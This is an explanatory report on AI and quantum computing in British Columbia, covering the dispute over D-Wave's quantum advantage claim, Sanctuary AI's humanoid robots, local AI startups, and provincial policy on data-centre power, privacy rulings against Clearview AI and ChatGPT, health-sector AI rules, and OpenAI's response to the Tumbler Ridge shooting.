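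Two groups responded with better methods the same month. Joseph Tindall's team at the Flatiron Institute in New York used a tensor network, a set of tables linked in the same pattern as the lattice. They kept the calculation manageable with belief propagation, in which neighbouring parts of the network exchange summaries until these stop changing. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports lower errors than the annealer's on square and diamond lattices and similar errors on cubic lattices. The team did not attempt the biclique. For a fixed annealing time, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of spins.

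In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025), of the Swiss university EPFL, described the quantum state with a formula whose parameters change over time, and estimated the changes by random sampling. They simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 spins in a few days on at most four graphics processors (GPUs), with an error below 7%. For the larger systems, they had to infer the error from an indirect measure. They estimated that their method could simulate D-Wave's largest diamond problem in a few hours using the entire Frontier supercomputer. They accepted that the annealer was faster, though less accurate.

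Scientific American's *Controversial ‘Quantum Advantage’ Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave* reports that researchers had also matched a Google claim and a 2023 IBM claim on ordinary computers. D-Wave's Andrew King told Physics World that easy simulations weren't enough and that "you need to do the hard ones as well".

In *Comment on*, their response to the Flatiron work, King and Nocera (2025) conceded that its errors were lower in some cases, but pointed out that the Flatiron team had covered only part of the original experiment. In *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025) then tested the Flatiron method on harder cases. It did much worse when each coupling had one of two values instead of a range, and when the anneal lasted longer. For the longest anneals, some of its estimates were worse than random sampling. Tindall's team had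 predicted that errors on cubic lattices would fall as the lattices grew from 54 to 128 spins, but Nocera's team found no sign of this.

For the 128-spin systems, however, no exact answer was available, so Nocera's team used the annealer's output as the reference and corrected for its estimated error. The correction worked on smaller systems, but it assumes that the annealer doesn't become less accurate as the system grows, which is part of the dispute. The results on smaller systems don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence against the Flatiron method.

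The argument resumed when *Science* published the Flatiron paper in 2026. In a statement on May 26, D-Wave (2026) objected that the work still left out the biclique, the largest lattices, the two-valued couplings and some measurements. Its objection about size is weaker for the diamond lattice, because Tindall and colleagues simulated systems of up to 900 qubits there, although they could check the errors only indirectly. D-Wave was right that nobody had yet answered its claim about the biclique.

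Two responses came within four months. In *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, Dries Sels (2026), who also co-wrote the Flatiron paper, replaced the quantum spins with ordinary rotating arrows that start in random directions, and averaged over many runs. This gave a scaling exponent of 5.96, where theory predicts 6, and took very little computation. In D-Wave's version, each site is a pair of strongly linked spins. Sels left this feature out, saying it was a product of the hardware and would be easy to add. He checked the method against exact results only for up to 16 qubits, though its accuracy improved with size.

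Roeland Wiersema, a co-author of D-Wave's original paper who is now at the Flatiron Institute, gave the broader answer. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026), he improved the EPFL approach and roughly matched the annealer's error on all four arrangements, at sizes where a reliable reference exists. Cubic lattices were the hardest to simulate. On a 72-spin biclique, which the reference method cannot handle, his results differed from the annealer's by about 7.6%. The simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, compared with seconds on the annealer, and the largest problems still require too much computation. He left the two-valued couplings for future work.

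D-Wave still has a large advantage in speed, and nobody has reproduced the whole experiment. But the figure of a million years describes an older method and is no longer a sensible estimate of how long the best classical method would take, at least for the diamond lattice. The company's description of the task as a "useful, real-world problem" is also generous. Mohammad Amin, its chief scientist, pointed out to Science News that magnetic materials matter in phones and hard drives, but the experiment simulated random models and did not design a material.

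### Machine learning on D-Wave's machines

King and colleagues suggested that the *Science* result could lead to an advantage in AI, but it is not evidence that annealers improve AI. They also noted that the biclique has uses in generative AI. It has the same two-group structure as the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of neural network. Training such a network requires samples from its current distribution. These are slow to produce on an ordinary computer, and an annealer might supply them faster.

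Steven Adachi and Maxwell Henderson of Lockheed Martin tried this in 2015, in *Application of Quantum Annealing to Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on shrunken images of handwritten digits, using a D-Wave machine for the sampling. Compared with contrastive divergence, the standard shortcut for training such networks, their method reached similar or better accuracy in far fewer training iterations. However, fewer iterations don't necessarily mean less training time, and other kinds of neural network were already much better at recognising digits.

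In a 2017 *Nature* experiment with a more informative baseline, Alex Mott, Joshua Job and colleagues used a D-Wave machine to choose how to combine many weak clues into one test for whether a particle collision had produced a Higgs boson. The test worked about as well as physicists' usual methods, and somewhat better with little training data. But simulated annealing on an ordinary computer did about as well, so the benefit came from how they had set up the problem, not the quantum hardware. Neither experiment showed a quantum advantage in machine learning. Sels argues that his and related results also seriously limit the prospects for a practical advantage in optimisation.

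Much of D-Wave's technical work still happens in Burnaby, the address its researchers give on their papers. D-Wave (2024) called the site near Vancouver its "Quantum Center of Excellence". But the company is moving its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Boca Raton, Florida. It expects the move at the end of 2026 and also plans an important research and development facility in Boca Raton, according to *FY 2025 Revenue Increased 179% Year over Year* (D-Wave, 2026). Palm Beach County, which includes Boca Raton, has been using nearly $15 million in state and federal money to try to attract the quantum computing industry, according to *Palm Beach County bets on quantum computing* (DiPaolo, 2026).

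### Sanctuary AI

Sanctuary set out to build a general-purpose robot that could do many kinds of manual work without a redesign for each. In May 2023 it introduced Phoenix, a humanoid about 170 cm tall and weighing about 70 kg. The company put much of its effort into the hands because it reasoned that most manual jobs depend on them more than on legs. Hydraulic fluid, routed through small valves, moves the fingers. Hydraulics can deliver more force than electric motors of the same size, but they can leak and are harder to miniaturise.

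Sanctuary's control software, Carbon, turns an instruction in ordinary language into a plan and then into movements. It combines language models with explicit logical rules and skills learned from examples. Many of the examples come from teleoperation, in which a pilot sees through the robot's cameras and remotely moves its arms and hands while the system records what the robot senses and does. Sanctuary then trains a model to produce similar movements without a pilot. This is a practical way to get data that doesn't exist on the internet, but it is slow because someone has to perform each example.

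The company's best-known trial took place in early 2023 at a Mark's clothing store in Langley, southeast of Vancouver, and used a robot that predated Phoenix. Sanctuary reported that the robot completed 110 retail tasks in a week, including packing goods, folding clothes, labelling and cleaning. The figure counts different tasks, so it gives little indication of how quickly or reliably the robot did them. Sanctuary's robots also relied heavily on human pilots at the time, so the trial is better evidence of the body's versatility than of the robot's ability to work alone.

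Sanctuary's two best-known founders left in 2024. Gildert went first, and the company reportedly ousted Rose that November (McLauchlan, 2026, *Robotics startup Sanctuary AI appoints former MDA exec as CEO*). About 30 layoffs followed. James Wells, the chief commercial officer, was interim chief executive until June 2026, when Daniel Friedmann, the board's chair, replaced him. Friedmann had led the space company MDA for more than 20 years, including while it engineered the Canadarm2 robotic arm. Sanctuary says it has raised more than $140 million, not counting a recent investment from the Japanese company Zeon.

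The same month, Sanctuary announced that it would put its software on robots already on the market instead of waiting for humanoids to become common. As evidence, it cited a test with an unnamed car-parts supplier. *Sanctuary AI Evolves Model to Offer Software for Other Robotics Platforms* (Thomas, 2026), which relies on the company's account, reports that a robot plugged a flexible wire into a moving target on a conveyor every 2.5 seconds, with a 99.5% success rate. This is a respectable result if it holds up, because flexible parts change shape when touched, which makes them difficult for ordinary factory robots.

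At that pace, a 0.5% failure rate means about seven failures an hour. Whether a factory could accept that depends on how easily the robot or a worker can fix a missed plug. Thomas's report doesn't give the number of attempts or say how long the system ran without help. Even so, a customer can learn more from the speed and success rate on one production task than from the earlier count of 110 tasks. The achievement is also much narrower than the general-purpose worker that Sanctuary was founded to build. Olivia Norton, the co-founder who remains as chief technology officer, presents the new approach as a step towards industrial humanoids, which are still on the company's roadmap.

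### Other AI companies

Some of D-Wave's machine-learning staff later started Variational AI, a Vancouver company that designs drug molecules on ordinary computers. A chemist specifies the properties a drug should have, such as binding to one protein and not to similar ones, and the company's generative model, Enki, proposes molecules to make and test. In 2025 the company announced a deal with the drug maker Merck worth up to $349 million. That total includes milestone payments that depend on later success, so it is better evidence of Merck's interest than of how well the molecules work.

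Inverted AI grew out of research at UBC, where its co-founder Frank Wood is a professor. It sells simulated traffic to developers of self-driving cars. One part of the product places cars and pedestrians on a map, and another predicts how each will move next, based on recordings of real road users. Developers can test a car's software against simulated drivers who hesitate, cut in or make mistakes, which simple scripted traffic rarely does. The value of these tests depends on whether the simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes about as often as real ones, which is hard to measure because serious crashes are rare.

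Two founders started Gumloop in a Vancouver bedroom in 2023. Its software lets office workers automate tasks by connecting blocks on a screen. For example, one block might read incoming emails, the next might use a language model to pick out the order details, and a third might enter them in a spreadsheet. The company raised $17 million in January 2025 and is now based in San Francisco, as is Clune's company, Recursive.

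## How does British Columbia promote and regulate AI?

British Columbia has no general AI law. The province promotes AI as an industry and hopes to keep technology companies such as D-Wave and Sanctuary AI. Most of the legal limits on AI come from its privacy and electricity laws.

### Provincial and federal powers

Canada's constitution does not mention AI, so each level of government deals with the parts that fall under its existing powers. The federal government is responsible for criminal law, trade between provinces and with other countries, and the approval of medical devices. The provinces run hospitals and schools and regulate most local business, including electricity. British Columbia's privacy law covers most private organisations within the province, while the federal one covers banks, telecommunications companies and data that crosses borders.

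Canada's federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. The bill would have put duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems, but it lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before a final vote.

In June 2026 the federal government released its "AI for All" strategy. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies risks and evaluates models. It also announces new privacy and online safety laws, but *AI For All* (2026), an analysis by the Vancouver law firm Clark Wilson, found little detail on what these would require.

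The strategy leaves British Columbia to decide how its hospitals, schools and officials use AI, and how much power data centres get. Some of the money may also be harder to get in Vancouver. For example, $130 million for turning research into businesses is meant for programmes at the national AI institutes, none of which is in the province. Ben Daniel, an AI professor at the University of Northern British Columbia, warned in CKPG Today's *Literacy not enough, UNBC AI prof says* (2026) that only some Canadians would benefit if remote communities still lacked reliable access to technology.

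### The minister of state for AI

British Columbia has a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies, Rick Glumac, a junior minister with a narrower job than a full minister's. Each fiscal year (April to March), a regulation lists the results he has to achieve, under an act that ties part of ministers' pay to such targets. The table compares B.C. Treasury Board's *Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies Expected Results* (2025) with the board's 2026 list.

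| Required result | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold round tables with technology leaders to find investment opportunities | Yes | Yes, and to advance the province's Look West economic strategy | Investment |
| Support businesses in adopting AI, and identify barriers, by meeting their leaders | Yes | Yes | Adoption |
| Promote AI adoption by speaking at conferences and other events | Yes | Yes | Adoption |
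| Give Ottawa a British Columbia perspective on AI laws and policies | Yes | Yes | Federal policy |
| Argue for a fair share of federal funding for new technologies and the low-carbon economy | Yes | Yes | Investment |
| Help local technology companies get access to government contracts | No | Yes | Business support |
| Report to Cabinet on the other results | By March 31, 2026 | By March 31, 2027 | Reporting |

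Four of the six results for the first year and five of the seven for the second concern adoption, investment or support for business. None concerns AI safety. Glumac could raise safety when he gives the federal government the province's perspective, but the regulation doesn't require him to. Most of the results are activities, such as meetings and speeches, so he could achieve all of them even if no more businesses adopted AI.

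The opposition says the province has no plan. Gavin Dew, the Conservative critic for AI, pointed out in June 2026 that Glumac had been in his job for eight months without producing a strategy. In a statement from the Conservative Party of BC, Dew also accused the government of contradicting itself, because ministers had said in the spring that they were working closely with Ottawa or shaping its strategy, and Glumac then criticised that strategy. Dew thinks Ottawa should write the rules, but that each province needs a plan based on its own strengths and gaps.

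Glumac had already made the government's case in an article for Vancouver Tech Journal. He cited Look West, a committee on teaching AI skills in schools, tests of digital tools in medical laboratories, and work with SFU and the telecommunications companies Telus and Bell to win federal AI funding. Under Look West, AI and quantum computing are priority sectors, and the government aims to double technology employment to 400,000 within ten years.

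Dew was right that the province had no dedicated AI strategy. These are real policies, but Look West is a jobs strategy that includes AI. Glumac's required results for the current year, which ends in March 2027, don't include writing an AI strategy. Some in the industry would be content without one as long as the province also doesn't regulate AI. Jill Tipping, president of the BC Tech Association, said in BCBusiness' *Is B.C. building its own AI future—or someone else’s?* that provincial AI regulation would be "a really bad idea".

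### Electricity for data centres

The province's firmest limit on the AI industry is on access to electricity. BC Hydro, the public utility that supplies 95% of the population, previously had to connect any customer who met its conditions. Data centres were asking for so much power that the province doubted BC Hydro could supply them all. In November 2025 the legislature passed Bill 31, which allows special rules for data centres and for plants that make hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) requires AI and other data centres that want 10 megawatts (MW) or more to compete for power, but doesn't require this of mines, sawmills, factories or natural gas plants.

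The first competition opened on January 30, 2026. It offers up to 300 MW to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones over two years. A constant 300 MW comes to about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough for some 260,000 homes that use 10,000 each. BC Hydro (2026) set out the process:

1. Applicants have to show that they can finance the project and agree to pay at least 10% more than the normal rates. They also have to agree to cut at least 10% of their demand on a day's notice, without compensation, for at least 144 hours a year.
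2. BC Hydro studies whether it can connect each project that passes, and the applicant pays a fee for the study.
3. Applicants can then improve their price and offer larger cuts in demand.
4. BC Hydro scores each project out of 100. Its own costs and benefits count for 30 points, data sovereignty for 30, benefits to the local and provincial economy for 20, environmental effects for 10, and benefits to First Nations for 10.
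5. It ranks AI and conventional data centres separately and selects from the top of each list until the power runs out.

Data sovereignty here means roughly how free a data centre and its contents are from foreign control. It carries as much weight in the scoring as BC Hydro's costs and benefits, so a Canadian company could beat a foreign one that offers more money. Applicants get no points for how safe their AI is.

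The required cuts in demand are small. Under the minimum requirement, a 100-megawatt data centre running constantly would lose 1,440 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.16% of its electricity. The cuts still help BC Hydro because it can request them when demand is highest.

The government argues that data centres benefit the province less than using the same power to electrify traditional industries. Glumac told BCBusiness that the aim was to keep rates low and save power for projects that create more jobs. Dew called the policy "stupid" and compared it to rationing butter in wartime. The jobs argument is plausible, because a finished data centre employs few people for the power it uses. It mostly leaves out the value of having computing power nearby, which local AI companies might want even if the data centre employs almost nobody.

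The limit also has exceptions. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), projects that had already signed a key agreement with BC Hydro or paid a design deposit could continue without competing. *AI data centres will have to compete for B.C. power* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Bell said it had already secured 500 MW for six sites in the province. That is more than the whole competition offers. BC Hydro was due to tell applicants the outcome in mid-September 2026 and expects to hold the next competition in early 2028.

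### Privacy law and Clearview AI

British Columbia has two main privacy laws. The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) covers private organisations, and the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers public bodies, such as ministries, universities and health authorities. Both apply when an AI system collects, uses or discloses information about an identifiable person, although neither was written for AI. Under PIPA, an organisation generally needs the person's consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Under FIPPA, a public body usually relies on legal authority instead of consent, and must assess the privacy effects of a new system.

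The rules for the same software can therefore depend on where it is used. For example, AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes, are covered by PIPA in private clinics and by FIPPA in hospitals. The privacy commissioner's guidance on scribes covers only private clinics, according to Mondaq's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines*. Michael Harvey, the commissioner, said in CTV News' *B.C.’s privacy watchdog weighs in on health AI boom* (2025) that the laws need reform but already apply to AI.

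The main test of PIPA's reach is the case of Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, mostly to police and other government agencies. As DWW's *Clearview AI breached BC privacy law, appeal court holds* explains, Clearview's software collected photographs of faces from public websites around the world, including social media, and stored them with related data. Customers could upload a photograph of a stranger and look for matches. The people in the database had not agreed to have their photographs collected, stored or searched.

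The privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec jointly investigated Clearview and found that it had broken federal and provincial law. Clearview left the Canadian market during the investigation. In 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to stop offering the service in the province. The commissioner also ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting the facial data of people there without consent, and to delete what it already had.

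Clearview challenged the order in court and lost twice. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, ruled that Clearview needed consent even for photographs on public profiles, according to Torys' *Saving face(s)* (2025). PIPA has an exception for some public sources, such as newspapers and magazines, but the court accepted the commissioner's view that it doesn't cover social media.

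Clearview also argued that the law didn't apply to an American company that no longer did business in the province. The Court of Appeal rejected this too in February 2026. Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026) summarises the test as whether a company's online activities have a "real and substantial connection" to British Columbia, which is possible without an office or customers there.

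Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in April 2026 and filed its final written argument on June 1. The request was still pending on June 4, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). The court has some reason to take the case, because a judge in Alberta found in 2025 that a similar consent rule in that province restricted freedom of expression too broadly.

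The rulings give the commissioner clear authority over foreign AI companies, but the order is hard to enforce. A photograph often doesn't show where the person in it lives, which is presumably why the order requires best efforts. The commissioner also has few practical ways to compel a company with no staff or property in Canada to comply.

### The ChatGPT investigation

The consent rule matters even more for chatbots, because developers train them on text from across the internet. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT in April 2023, and the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec joined it. The four commissioners published their findings on May 6, 2026. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, and OpenAI had retired its early models by then.

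The commissioners found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, including details of people's health and political views, without valid consent. They also found that it had done too little to warn users about false statements and had not given everyone an effective way to see, correct or delete their information.

OpenAI now uses a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. It also promised to give users clearer notices and easier access to their data, with the last deadlines in November 2026. It agreed to send the commissioners quarterly reports until it has met its commitments.

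The federal commissioner considered the improvements enough to call the complaint "conditionally resolved". British Columbia's commissioner acknowledged them but left the complaint "unresolved". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes this to PIPA's different consent requirements, which models trained on scraped data still contravene.

British Columbia's conclusion probably applies to most leading chatbots, since their developers also train on scraped text. Asking everyone mentioned on the internet for consent would be almost impossible. Unless the legislature changes PIPA or the commissioner tries to enforce it against the whole industry, the province will have a strict rule that the most widely used AI products don't follow.

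### AI in health care

The province has more direct control over AI in its own health system. The B.C. Ministry of Health's *Responsible AI Policy Framework for the B.C. Health Sector* (2026) applies to the ministry and the health authorities, which run the hospitals. It also covers systems that outside companies build for them or use to serve them. It doesn't apply to doctors who work only in private practice, although many of them use AI scribes.

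The framework has some specific requirements:

- Staff have to assess the risks before and while they buy, build or use an AI system, and again after any major change. This includes AI features inside other software.
- Patients and others have to give informed consent if a system uses information that could identify them, or if they interact with an AI agent.
- A person has to check the output of any system that supports a diagnosis.
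- Each system needs an owner who is accountable for it, and staff have to report failures.
- If a system harms or threatens patients in a way that nobody can justify or mitigate, staff have to stop using it immediately.

The framework covers, for example, the cancer registry's system for sorting pathology reports, because the registry belongs to a provincial health authority. Someone therefore has to assess the system's risks. But the rule that a person must check every result probably doesn't apply, because the system sorts reports after a diagnosis rather than helping to make one.

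The framework's enforcement is weak because it is a policy, not a law, and sets no penalties. It relies on managers, contracts and internal reports. The first compliance date is August 31, 2027, and the ministry still has to settle the compliance process with the health authorities. The framework is also somewhat unclear about its legal basis, because its section on consent cites PIPA as an example, while FIPPA is the privacy law that covers health authorities.

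### After the Tumbler Ridge shooting

British Columbia's most urgent dispute with an AI company began after a mass shooting in the northern town of Tumbler Ridge on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged posts describing gun violence scenarios, but it did not contact police until after the attack. The case raised the question of when companies should have to report such users.

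The province first urged Ottawa to set one national threshold for reporting threats of violence, according to iNFOnews.ca. On March 5, Premier David Eby met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge* reports that Eby asked for an apology to Tumbler Ridge and for OpenAI's support for a federal duty to report that would cover all AI companies. Altman agreed to apologize, and OpenAI agreed to work with the province on recommendations for federal standards. Altman published the apology in April. Eby called it "grossly insufficient", according to Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

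OpenAI also changed its criteria for reporting accounts to police. It wrote to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. These changes address the failure to report that account, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a credible threat and can change its criteria again. CJME reported that Eby objected to leaving reporting up to the companies at all.

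A legal duty would need a carefully chosen threshold. If it were too low, companies would send police a lot of fiction and angry talk, and people might stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot even when they wanted help. If it were too high, companies could fail to report a case like this one. PIPA already lets organisations disclose personal information without consent in some emergencies, so the main change would be to require disclosure rather than just allow it.

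On June 10 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot operators to "act responsibly" and protect children. According to Clark Wilson's summary, the bill includes age checks to keep children away from pornography. These duties are more general than the reporting threshold Eby had asked for, and they would apply only if Parliament passes the bill.

British Columbia has hired law firms in Vancouver and California to look for ways to hold OpenAI liable (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In a later statement, the province said it was still exploring its options and complained that OpenAI had not matched its commitments with "meaningful action" for the people most affected (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Any provincial lawsuit would be separate from those that families have already started. It might win compensation or clarify what OpenAI owed the public,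 but it would probably take years, and other AI companies would still have no fixed rule about when to call the police.
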